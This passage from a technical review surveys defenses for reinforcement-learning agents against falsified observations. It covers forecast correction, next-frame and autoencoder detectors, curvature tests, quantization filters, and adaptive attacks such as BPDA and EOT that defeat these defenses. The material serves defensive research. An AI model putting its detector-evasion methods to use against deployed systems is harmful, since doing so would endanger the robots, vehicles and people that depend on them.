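| kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 | not reported |

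Over the five mazes, forecasts alone average 28.7, and adding DMBP raises this only to 29.7. This is roughly what the corridor calculation predicts, because subtracting an imperfect forecast leaves a smaller constant offset that DMBP does not remove. In one large maze, DMBP reduced the average position error from 1.76 to 1.69, while FORL reduced it to 0.87. Ada and colleagues gave DMBP an advantage in the comparison by trying several noise settings for it and reporting the best result.

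They give no scores for DMBP without forecasts and say only that it performs worse. DMBP starts from a known true state, as Yang and Xu assumed when deriving their loss, but that state isn't available when the offset is present from the first reading. The closest comparison is FORL's own diffusion model without forecasts, in the last column. It averages 27.4 over the mazes, about the same as DMBP with forecasts and two and a half times the score of an uncorrected policy. But it can mistake one place for a similar one, and in the medium antmaze it scores 5.0, compared with 18.9 for the uncorrected policy.

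Robust training did not solve the problem either. In the large maze2d task, RORL scored 2.8 without correction and 71.9 with FORL. Smoothing protects a policy against small errors, but these offsets can make the agent appear to be in a different part of the maze.

FORL depends on forecasts that are at least roughly right. On one of the electricity records, it reduced the forecast's position error by 57%. On exchange rates, which Lag-Llama predicted worst, the reduction was only 4%. With exchange-rate offsets in the kitchen environment, FORL's correction lowered the policy's score from 18.5 to 10.3.

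Ada and colleagues also let the offset change every 50 steps within an episode. FORL then scored 73.3 in the medium maze2d, against 46.0 for forecasts only, but 54.1 against 51.5 in the medium antmaze. Each change in the offset adds a false jump to the readings, since the offset no longer cancels at that step. The diffusion model can apparently tolerate one such jump in 50 steps. An attacker who altered the offset at every step would falsify every change in the model's input, and Ada and colleagues did not test offsets chosen to deceive the agent.

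## Detecting perturbed observations and replacing them

A denoiser applied to every observation also alters unperturbed ones, which can lower the return even without an attack, as it did for DP-DQN in Freeway. A detector can avoid much of this loss because the agent replaces only the observations that the detector flags and passes the rest to the policy unchanged.

A detector computes a number, called the test statistic, from the observation and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more perturbations but also flags more genuine observations. The response to an alarm also matters, because the agent still has to act at that step.

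### Predicting the next frame

If the ball in Pong is moving left, an agent that remembers the last few frames can predict where the next frame will show it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector on this idea. At each time step it works as follows:

1. A prediction network receives the last few frames and the actions the agent took, and predicts the current frame.
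2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once from the predicted frame and once from the received frame.
3. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities: D = Σₐ |π(a | predicted) − π(a | received)|.
4. If D exceeds a threshold H, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise it acts on the received one.

Suppose the policy moves the paddle up, holds it or moves it down with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the predicted frame, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the received frame. D is then 1.4 out of a possible 2. If the probabilities for the received frame were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, D would be 0.2.

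Comparing pixels would work less well than comparing action probabilities. The attack budget in these tests was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps, and even a good predictor probably makes larger errors. But the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the policy, so it changes the action probabilities a lot. A perturbation that doesn't change them goes undetected, but it also does no harm at that step.

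Lin and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each game on a million frames. They recorded the frames while an agent played and took a random action 30% of the time, so that the data also covered situations a good player would avoid. During an attack, the predictor's history contains perturbed frames. Lin and colleagues argue that this matters little because the attacker designed the perturbations to mislead the policy, not the predictor. In a test with 200 consecutive attacked frames, D remained a useful signal. Their argument fails if the attacker also targets the predictor, and *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes perturbations within ε that mislead such predictive models.

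The experiments tested DQN agents against three attacks in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the full budget, in the direction that most increases the policy's error. The basic iterative method repeats this in smaller steps, much like PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimization to balance the size of the perturbation against its effect. The attacker knew the policy but not the detector, and perturbed a random half of the time steps.

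Lin and colleagues compared visual foresight with three single-frame detectors that they adapted from image classification. In all five games, visual foresight gave a better balance of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of successful perturbations that the detector flags). One of the three detectors was an autoencoder with nearly the same network as the frame predictor and the same amount of training data, so its lower performance suggests that visual foresight's advantage comes from using past frames and actions. The published curves do not include a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which makes them hard to compare with later detectors.

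Acting on the predicted frame also preserved much of the agent's score, even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the time steps, whereas taking a random action after each alarm did not. The detector therefore protects the agent only because the predicted frame is a sensible replacement for the flagged one.

Detection and replacement both depend on the predictor's accuracy. In Pong, Lin and colleagues tested versions of the predictor saved after 40,000 to 640,000 training iterations, and the more accurate ones detected attacks better. The method suits games and robots in controlled settings, where the next frame is fairly predictable. But if an enemy ship appears at random, the predicted frame will not contain it. The policy may then choose different actions for the observed and predicted frames, causing a false alarm, and the agent would act on the predicted frame as if the ship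 were not there.

Some newer agents already contain such a predictor, called a world model, which they use for planning or training. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) monitors the prediction error of the world model in DreamerV3, a widely used agent. The error rose when the researchers abruptly changed the simulated environment, and in one task it more than doubled. The agent's observations remained accurate in that experiment.

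*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tests whether a world model's prediction error can reveal false observations. The model, LeWorldModel, predicts a compressed version of the next image, and its "surprise" is the squared difference between the predicted and actual versions. In 498 clips, the attacker shifted a block by 17 pixels in a single frame. Surprise rose by a factor of 23 to 132, and the detector caught every case, since a real block can't jump and return. If the shift lasted, surprise should spike only in its first frame, because later predictions would start from the shifted position. Surprise also can't reveal a false goal image, the picture that shows the agent what to achieve, because the model never predicts that image.

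### Rebuilding a sequence of sensor readings

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for robots that observe a list of numbers. The detector uses an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The compressed version cannot hold every detail, so the network learns to rebuild patterns common in its training data and is less accurate on anything else.

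Their network is a recurrent variational autoencoder. "Recurrent" means that it carries a memory from step to step, so its version of the current reading depends on the earlier readings. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed numbers, and the decoder works from a random draw zₜ. Training on unperturbed runs maximizes

E[log p(oₜ | zₜ, past)] − KL(q(zₜ | oₜ, past) ‖ prior),

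where oₜ is the current observation and q is the encoder's distribution. The log p term rewards accurate rebuilding. KL measures how far q is from a reference distribution, the prior, and subtracting it keeps the encoder from storing each observation in its own arbitrary way. Here the prior is a Gaussian whose mean can change with the observations.

The detector compares every reading oₜ,ᵢ with its rebuilt version o′ₜ,ᵢ and raises an alarm when the largest difference exceeds a threshold C:

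maxᵢ |oₜ,ᵢ − o′ₜ,ᵢ| > C.

If the network rebuilt the true state perfectly, this difference would equal the attacker's largest change, which is at most ε. C must therefore be above the network's ordinary error but below ε. In Hopper, where ε is 0.075, the network must rebuild each of the 11 clean readings with an error below ε to avoid constant false alarms.

Xiong and colleagues first tuned C so that the detector missed almost no attacks, then improved the balance between missed attacks and false alarms as far as they could. This tuning requires examples of attacks, so the detection rate may be different for a new kind of attack.

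After an alarm, a second network of the same design estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on the estimate. This denoiser must learn from pairs of true and perturbed observations. ATLA obtains perturbed observations by letting an attacker mislead the agent while it moves, which could break a real robot. Xiong and colleagues instead recorded 10,000 or 20,000 unperturbed runs per robot, each with 1,000 observations, and computed attacks on the recordings. They used two attacks that need only the policy and its value function. The opposite attack works like MaxDiff, and the Q-function attack looks for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest value in the true state.

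The recordings come only from runs in which the robot was moving well. An attack that makes the robot stumble may put it in states that neither network was trained on. The same problem probably limited DMBP when it was trained on expert data.

The tests also included two attacks that the denoiser had not trained on: the learned optimal attacker of Zhang and colleagues and the "enchanting" attack. In the enchanting attack, a planner finds a harmful series of actions, and the attacker perturbs the observation to make the policy choose the first one, then plans again at the next step. All four attacks perturbed observations only when the value function predicted a low future return, to do the most damage with few perturbations.

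The table shows returns for a TD3 policy, which always takes the same action on the same input, and a PPO policy, which chooses partly at random. For each attack, the first number is the return without the defense and the second is the return with it. The attacker does not know about the defense.

| Robot and policy | Defended, no attack (share of clean return kept) | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
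|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 (97%) | 390 → 2,219 | 960 → 3,328 | 267 → 2,814 | 1,629 → 3,287 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 (100%) | 271 → 2,615 | 700 → 3,569 | 247 → 3,068 | 217 → 2,751 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 (100%) | 751 → 4,005 | 478 → 4,329 | 187 → 4,772 | 762 → 4,538 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 (99%) | 241 → 1,785 | 3,510 → 4,737 | −38 → 1,393 | 1,582 → 1,741 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 (91%) | 1,770 → 8,946 | 1,603 → 8,471 | 1,017 → 8,174 | 1,802 → 8,838 |
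| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 (95%) | 1,072 → 6,115 | 1,665 → 4,218 | 833 → 3,765 | 274 → 4,477 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 (100%) | 603 → 3,516 | −46 → 2,137 | −893 → 2,809 | 522 → 4,729 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 (97%) | −351 → 5,404 | −157 → 1,042 | 558 → 4,574 | 196 → 5,497 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 (98%) | 431 → 4,849 | 454 → 4,042 | 585 → 5,130 | 420 → 5,125 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 (97%) | 531 → 3,161 | 406 → 3,508 | 415 → 3,630 | 396 → 1,695 |

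Without an attack, the defended policies keep 91% to 100% of their undefended return, and the defense raises the return in all 40 attacked cases. The amount of protection varies widely. The TD3 policy for HalfCheetah loses less than a tenth of its defended clean return under any attack, while the PPO policy for Ant loses four fifths under the Q-function attack. The defended PPO policy for Walker2d scores 4,737 under the Q-function attack but only 3,980 without an attack, so returns must vary a lot between runs, and small differences mean little.

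An accurate denoiser does not guarantee a good return, because the same small error can evidently reduce one policy's return much more than another's. In Ant, under the opposite attack, the average error after denoising is almost the same for TD3 (0.022) and PPO (0.023), but TD3 keeps only 61% of its defended clean return, while PPO keeps 98%.

Xiong and colleagues compare their defense with ATLA, which has one trained policy per robot. Detect-and-denoise earns a higher average return over the four attacks in 6 of 10 cases and a higher worst return in 5. These totals overstate the defense's advantage, because ATLA trains PPO policies and half of the cases use TD3. Among the five PPO cases, detect-and-denoise has the higher average in two, Hopper and Walker2d, and the higher worst return only in Hopper. The defended TD3 policies do better than ATLA in four of five cases on both measures, partly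 because some of them were much better to begin with. The advantage is clearer without an attack, when the defended policies earn a higher return than ATLA in nine of ten cases.

The detector's accuracy on unperturbed observations is at least 95% for every robot and policy. Under attack, it misses fewer than 4% of perturbations but in some cases raises extra false alarms. For the PPO policy in Hopper under the opposite attack, it misses almost no perturbations, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is only 0.82. Since recall is about 1, precision is about 0.7, so roughly three in ten alarms are false.

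### Measuring how the policy's loss curves

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) introduces a detector called SO-INRD (second-order identification of non-robust directions). It examines how the policy network responds to a small change in the received image, and needs neither past observations nor a second network.

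Let a* be the action that the policy prefers on the received image s. The loss

J(s) = −log π(a* | s)

is low where the policy is confident in a*. The detector computes the gradient ∇J, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. It then changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope. If η is this change, the test statistic is

L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s)·η].

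The part in square brackets is the loss that a straight line would predict after the change. For example, suppose the loss is 0.20 and the line predicts 0.30. If the actual loss is 0.24, L is −0.06, so the loss curves downward. If the actual loss is 0.30, L is 0 and there is no measurable curve.

L is mostly negative and varies little on unperturbed screens, and it is higher on perturbed ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the mean and standard deviation of L over an unperturbed run, then flag any later screen whose L lies more than t standard deviations from that mean. They choose t to give the false-alarm rate they want, so calibration needs no examples of attacks.

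The difference in curvature follows, at least in part, from how an attacker finds a perturbation. Suppose the attacker wants the policy to choose a particular wrong action and searches for the image s that minimizes

f(s) = J_target(s) + D(s),

where J_target is low when the policy prefers the wrong action and D measures the distance from the true image. The argument then has three steps:

1. Assume that the search ends at a local minimum, where no small change reduces f. At such a point, f cannot curve downward in any direction.
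2. The curvature of f is the sum of the curvatures of J_target and D. If the curvature of D is at most c, that of J_target must be at least −c, because otherwise the sum would be negative.
3. If the attack succeeds, the policy now prefers the wrong action. J_target is then the same loss J that the detector measures, so L cannot be strongly negative.

A true screen has no such limit. Training adjusts the network's weights using all the screens the agent sees and never adjusts the pixels of any one screen, so the loss around a true screen may curve sharply downward. The evidence that it does comes from measurements, not from the proof.

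Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks violate the local-minimum assumption, since they often minimize something other than f and may stop before reaching a minimum. Their detector still works against these attacks. The table shows the percentage of perturbed screens the detector caught in seven Atari games at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Attack | River Raid | Road Runner | Alien | Seaquest | Boxing | Pong | Robotank |
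|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 |
| FGSM with momentum | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Nesterov momentum | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 86.5 | 100 | 95.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.0 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 71.3 |
| Elastic net | 77.7 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 68.7 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 81.5 |

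The results are nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the proof alone. FGSM takes a single step that need not end at a minimum, yet the detector finds almost all of its perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks minimize the kind of loss the proof assumes, but they are the hardest to detect, possibly because they search for very small perturbations, which may preserve more of the original screen's curvature. The local-minimum argument therefore explains at best part of why the detector works.

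Curvature carries information that simpler tests miss. A first-order version of the method, which adds random noise and measures only how much the loss changes, detects between 12% and 79% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, depending on the game. An earlier test from image classification, which measures how noise shifts the odds between classes, detects at most 12%.

SO-INRD does not specify a replacement for a flagged screen, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report detection rates instead of game scores. To keep playing, the agent would need a predicted frame, a denoiser or some safe default action. The agent would also still act on perturbed screens that the detector missed. In Seaquest, the detector would miss 313 of 1,000 consecutive screens perturbed by an elastic-net attack.

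### How often false alarms interrupt the agent

Because the detector runs at every step, even a false-alarm rate of a few percent causes many needless interventions. At a 5% rate, the highest that Xiong and colleagues found, a run of 1,000 unperturbed steps contains an average of 50. At the 1% rate that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used, it contains 10. The Atari agents in the visual-foresight experiments made 15 decisions per second, so a 1% rate would mean a false alarm about every seven seconds. Reducing that to one per hour would require a rate of about 0.002%.

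How many alarms are correct depends on how often the attacker strikes. Suppose a detector finds 90% of perturbed observations and has a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Perturbed steps out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share in the last row falls to 15%. An attacker who attacks only at a few critical moments therefore makes the alarms much less informative. Lin and colleagues measured precision with half of the steps under attack, so their result would not hold against such an attacker.

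Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of steps, a run of three would begin about once in 8,000 steps. In practice they probably cluster, because consecutive observations are similar and an unusual but genuine situation can last for many steps. Waiting for three alarms also lets the first two perturbed observations through. This may be acceptable when an operator only needs to know that an attack is under way, but not when a robot is next to a pit and could fall in before the third alarm.

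How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. In detect-and-denoise, the policy receives an estimate close to the true reading, so 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps may do little harm. A robot that stops and calls a technician that often is useless. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can also teach operators to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

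A designer can penalize false alarms during training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) considers an attacker who falsifies reported travel times to send cars onto slow roads. The detector is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. Its reward is lower when more cars are still on the road, and each false alarm reduces it further. Raising the false-alarm penalty should make the detector more cautious about raising alarms, so the designer has to decide how much traffic delay to accept to avoid a false alarm.

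A detector's false-alarm rate measured before deployment may not hold afterwards. *Spoofing the Latent State* also tested a statistic for checking whether a batch of compressed images follows the distribution expected from training. It flagged between 49% and 100% of unperturbed batches with little motion, too many for it to be useful in such scenes. An engineer who calibrates a detector on one unperturbed run, as SO-INRD allows, should therefore check that the run includes the unusual situations the agent will meet.

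### Faults that persist and faults in time

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight simple detectors on nine types of fault in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. Several detectors found perturbed observations reliably. Delayed observations and changes in how the spacecraft responds to actions were much harder to detect. A delayed observation is a real one from a moment earlier, so it doesn't look unusual on its own.

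These results provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. Mittag and colleagues perturbed the observations in recorded flights, so the policy never acted on the false readings, and nobody optimized the perturbations to mislead it. The benchmark is useful for comparing how different statistics respond to different faults. It also avoids a common error by comparing perturbed readings with clean readings from the same time step. Readings change as the spacecraft descends, so without this matching, a score that merely rose over time could look like a successful detector.

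One of the eight, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, addresses small errors that persist. It adds up the evidence over time:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the current error, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance. Suppose ν is 0.10, k is 0.05 and the alarm threshold for g is 0.5. A normal error of 0.10 reduces the total by 0.05, or leaves it at 0. If an attack raises the error to 0.20, the total grows by 0.05 per step and reaches the threshold after ten steps. A single error of 0.20 would raise it briefly to 0.05. CUSUM can therefore detect persistent errors that are too small to notice at any one step, but it reacts slowly and may miss a brief attack.

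Another detector in the benchmark uses several networks trained to predict the next state and draws several predictions from each. It scores an observation by the smallest error among all the predictions, so the score is high only if none of them is close. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score in a separate set of unperturbed data. This keeps false alarms rare, but the detector misses any perturbation that scores below the threshold.

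More elaborate statistics have not always helped. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* compared how likely each step is forward in time with how likely it is in reverse. This was not measurably better than using the forward prediction alone, which raised alarms sooner. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses two features instead of the hundreds of hand-made ones in an earlier detector, DEXTER, and runs much faster. *PolicyGuard* (2026) computes an uncertainty score at every step, but it mainly targets backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training) rather than noise within ε.

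### Filters that treat every observation

Some defenses skip detection and pass every observation through a filter that takes little compute. They need no threshold and raise no alarms, but they also alter unperturbed observations. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* averages the outputs of three filters: random noise, an autoencoder and principal component analysis (PCA). The experiments used a DQN agent that observes 25 numbers and drives on a simulated highway and in a simulated merging lane. Each figure in the table comes from 100 episodes.

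| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.6 | 0.03 | 11.9 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no filter | 5.9 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, random noise | 6.6 | 0.25 | 7.9 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.9 | 0.24 | 7.8 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.2 | 0.26 | 8.1 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of all three | 18.4 | 0.09 | 11.5 | 0.02 |

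The average clearly works better than any single filter, but the reason is unclear. Random noise does not remove the attacker's perturbation, so the noise filter alone passes a third of it into the average. The result may be specific to FGSM, the only attack tested, which takes one step and does not account for the filters. The experiment also does not test the filters without an attack, so it does not show how much they reduce the reward of a car that is not under attack.

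Quantization rounds observations so that small changes disappear. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested a simple version on image classifiers, reducing each color channel to 3 bits, or eight brightness levels. For a position sensor, an engineer might round every reading to the nearest meter. If the robot is at 5.9 and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.3 meters, every possible reading lies between 5.6 and 6.2 and rounds to 6, so the attack has no effect. But if the robot is at 5.6, the attacker can shift the reading to 5.4, which rounds to 5 instead of 6, so a change of 0.2 meters becomes a change of a full meter.

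With equal steps of width w, the attacker can push a reading across a boundary whenever the true value lies within ε of one. If true values are spread evenly, the attacker can do this for a share 2ε/w of them, up to 100%. In the example, the share is 60%. Wider steps reduce this share but give the agent less precise information about where it is.

In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested rounding on five simulated robots. They compared it with vector quantization, which replaces the whole list of readings with the closest entry in a codebook of typical states. The k-means algorithm builds the codebook during training by grouping similar states and storing each group's average. The policy trains on the quantized states, so it learns to act on cruder information. They also tested an autoencoder that learns to remove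 perturbations, which they used only after training the policy.

The table shows returns without an attack, then under PA-AD. The attacker knows the policy but not the filter.

| Robot | No filter | Rounding | Vector quantization | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,859 → −962 | 6,543 → 899 | 4,785 → 4,569 | 6,002 → 1,384 |
| Hopper | 3,476 → 1,028 | 3,516 → 1,774 | 3,253 → 2,997 | 3,195 → 1,499 |
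| Walker2d | 6,242 → 1,782 | 6,266 → 5,968 | 5,455 → 5,211 | 6,211 → 3,280 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 → 188 | 1,000 → 789 | 1,000 → 703 | 1,000 → 489 |
| Reacher | −3.7 → −21.4 | −3.8 → −17.3 | −4.5 → −14.1 | −3.7 → −14.9 |

Vector quantization makes the largest difference in Ant, where the return under attack is almost the same as without one. However, it lowers the clean return by 30%, far more than detect-and-denoise did on any robot. The codebook for Ant has 500,000 entries, but these are still sparse among all possible combinations of 111 readings. Because of this sparsity, a perturbation seldom changes the closest entry by much, but the entry also leaves out many details that the policy could use.

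Rounding works very well in Walker2d but poorly in Ant, and the step widths may explain part of this. In Ant, the steps are 0.05 wide and ε is 0.15, so the attacker can move any reading by about three steps. In Walker2d, the steps are 0.1 wide and ε is 0.05, so the attacker can push almost every reading to a neighboring value, but no further. Since that still alters most readings, the near-perfect score in Walker2d must have other causes too, such as training on rounded readings or an attacker who ignores the rounding. When the attacker takes the filters into account, the autoencoder loses nearly all its benefit, while vector quantization loses little.

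K-means becomes too slow for images. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) instead quantizes each number in the observation separately. Unlike plain rounding, the method learns where to place the allowed values, so they lie closer together where readings are common. It uses 8 or 16 values per sensor in the main robot tests and 4 per pixel in Atari games. Fewer values give more protection, but too few lower the return when there is no attack.

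In Freeway, a DQN agent with this filter scores 33.5 without an attack, almost the same as an unfiltered agent's 33.9. Under PGD, it scores 32.9 at a budget of 3/255 and 28.1 at 5/255, while the unfiltered agent scores 0 at both. Plain rounding does nearly as well in this game, scoring 32.7 and 27.8. The filter also raises the score of a policy already trained with RADIAL from 28.5 to 32.4 at 5/255.

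The approach reaches its limit in Pong, where the filtered agent loses almost every point at 10/255, scoring −20.3. DP-DQN scored 19.7 under PGD at 15/255, although in a separate experiment with somewhat different settings. Because the filter rounds each pixel separately, it cannot use the rest of the screen to correct a mistake. If a large area's brightness is close to the boundary between two allowed values, the attacker can push many of its pixels to the wrong value at once. A diffusion model can still infer from the surrounding image what the area should look like.

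## Attacks designed with knowledge of the defense

In the earlier example, a robot rounds each position reading to the nearest meter, and an attacker can shift readings by up to 0.3 meters. The robot is at 5.6 meters. An attacker who knows only the policy calculates that an input of 5.9 would mislead it, and reports 5.9. But 5.9 rounds to 6, as does the true reading, so the attack has no effect. An attacker who also knows about the rounding reports 5.4, which rounds to 5, and the policy acts on the wrong position. Testing only 5.9 would make rounding look like complete protection.

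The same problem affects tests of any denoiser or detector. Write D for everything between the sensor and the policy, including any decision to replace an observation. An adaptive attack looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that maximizes

E[harm(π(D(s + δ)))],

where E averages over D's random draws. An attack on the bare policy maximizes harm(π(s + δ)) instead. If it fails, the result shows only that D disrupts perturbations designed for a different agent. With SA-DQN or RADIAL this gap does not arise, because the policy is the whole defense and any attack on it is an attack on the whole.

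### Why an attack can fail against a weak defense

Most attacks search for a harmful perturbation by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each input number would change the output. Thresholds, random draws and long denoising chains can all disrupt this search, so an attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists.

Rounding changes its output only when the reading crosses a threshold. Moving the reading from 5.6 to 5.61 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to search, even though 5.4 would round to 5 and mislead the robot. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the output with the real rounding but computes the gradient as if rounding left the number unchanged. A detector's alarm is also either on or off, so the attacker instead uses the number that triggers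 it, such as a prediction error, which changes smoothly.

Random draws in the defense make the attacker's gradient noisy. Suppose the useful part of the gradient has size 1 and a single draw adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. One draw gives almost no information about the right direction, but averaging 100 draws reduces the error to 0.5. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation (EOT). *NADD* (2026) proposes a diffusion purifier for image classifiers and tests it with EOT over 20 draws, which would leave an error of about 1.1 in this example.

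The main problem with long chains is the computation they require. A diffusion purifier may run its network dozens or hundreds of times on one image, and an exact gradient must pass back through every run. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore combines BPDA with EOT instead of differentiating through the whole chain. Even so, each random draw needs a full run of the purifier, and the paper leaves one competing defense out of the adaptive test because that defense needs three diffusion passes.

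BPDA works well only if the defense changes its input very little. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blurring and JPEG compression come close to meeting this condition, but diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images. A gradient that ignores those alterations can point in the wrong direction, so a high score against BPDA is weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

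A zero gradient can also reflect real robustness. In the earlier Pong example, where a pixel must be either 87 or 236, an ideal denoiser returns 236 for every reading from 221 to 251. The gradient is zero because no change within the budget of 15 can alter the result. To distinguish this case from the rounding example, a tester has to search for attacks more widely or without gradients.

An attacker can use reinforcement learning for such a search. If the agent is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent and its denoiser as part of the environment, and needs only the rewards that follow from its perturbations to train against them. If the defense has a memory, the attacker's state must include both the true state and that memory, because the same perturbed observation can have different effects after different histories. Training can also fail to find a good attack, as it did for the learned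 optimal attacker in Pong.

An attacker who knows about the defense can always use the attack that ignores it, and an attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller perturbation. So if an agent does clearly better against an attacker with either advantage than against one without it, the search for a strong attack has failed.

### Defenses that failed when researchers tested them again

This problem appeared first in image classification. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defenses and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which hinder the search for harmful perturbations without removing them. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using BPDA among other techniques. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses, although many of the papers proposing them had included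 adaptive tests. Their advice, as Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen summarize it, is to keep the attack simple and to optimize a quantity that corresponds closely to defeating the whole defense.

The 2022 paper that introduced DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, tested it with gradients through the whole chain. It saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate steps by solving an equation instead of storing them. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-evaluated diffusion purifiers in 2023 and recommended PGD with EOT. *NADD* cites their results as evidence that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

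*Keep It Real* (2025) is mainly about purification by image compression, but its small experiment with a diffusion purifier shows how much the choice of attack can matter. An attack that relied on a U-Net, a type of image network, for its gradients left accuracy at 69%, no lower than the base accuracy. An attack with 100 steps of PGD used more compute, taking two days on two A100 graphics processors. It reduced accuracy to an average of 28% over the last 50 steps, or about 20% counting the images that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

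In that experiment, accuracy also varied from step to step, falling as low as 22%, because the purifier's random draws sometimes cause errors on images that the classifier usually labels correctly. Reporting the minimum would count some of these chance errors as successes for the attacker, so the average over many steps is a fairer estimate.

Simple filters can also lose most of their protection. In 2026 tests with web-shop pages, Lin and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the filter. The agent's accuracy on attacked pages fell from 40% to 8% with JPEG compression, and from 40% to 12% with added random noise. Each estimate is uncertain by about ten percentage points, much less than either drop. The attack took fairly little compute, using BPDA for the compression and averaging over only two draws of the noise at each step.

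### Detect-and-denoise against an informed attacker

Xiong and colleagues tested their defense against attackers with full access to both its networks. For three of their four attacks, they replaced the bare policy with the denoiser and policy together, and added a term meant to prevent alarms. For the learned optimal attack, they trained a new attacker against the defended agent.

The table shows how much the defended agent's return changed when the attacker learned of the defense. A negative number means that this knowledge helped the attacker.

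| Robot and policy | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | +63% | +6% | +17% | +4% |
| Hopper, PPO | −16% | −18% | −12% | −11% |
| Walker2d, TD3 | +19% | +10% | 0% | +5% |
| Walker2d, PPO | +12% | −18% | −16% | +17% |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | −14% | +6% | +8% | +3% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | −23% | +10% | +17% | +20% |
| Ant, TD3 | −28% | −17% | −14% | −18% |
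| Ant, PPO | −24% | +40% | +11% | −22% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | +9% | +28% | −3% | −6% |
| Humanoid, PPO | +28% | +23% | +1% | +6% |

The largest loss was 28%, which left the TD3 policy for Ant with a return of about 2,530, less than half its return with the defense and no attack. But the agent did better against the informed attacker in 23 of the 40 cases. The return of the TD3 policy for Hopper rose 63%, from 2,219 to about 3,600, which is roughly its return with neither an attack nor a defense, so this adaptive attack did essentially no harm. Some small gains may be chance, but one this large suggests that the attacker's search failed.

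Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to random draws in both networks and to the attacker's need to fool the policy and the detector at once. These difficulties explain why the search is hard, but not why an attacker who knows about the defense should do worse than one who ignores it, since the informed attacker could ignore it too. Averaging over many draws would have dealt with the randomness, but Xiong and colleagues do not describe doing so.

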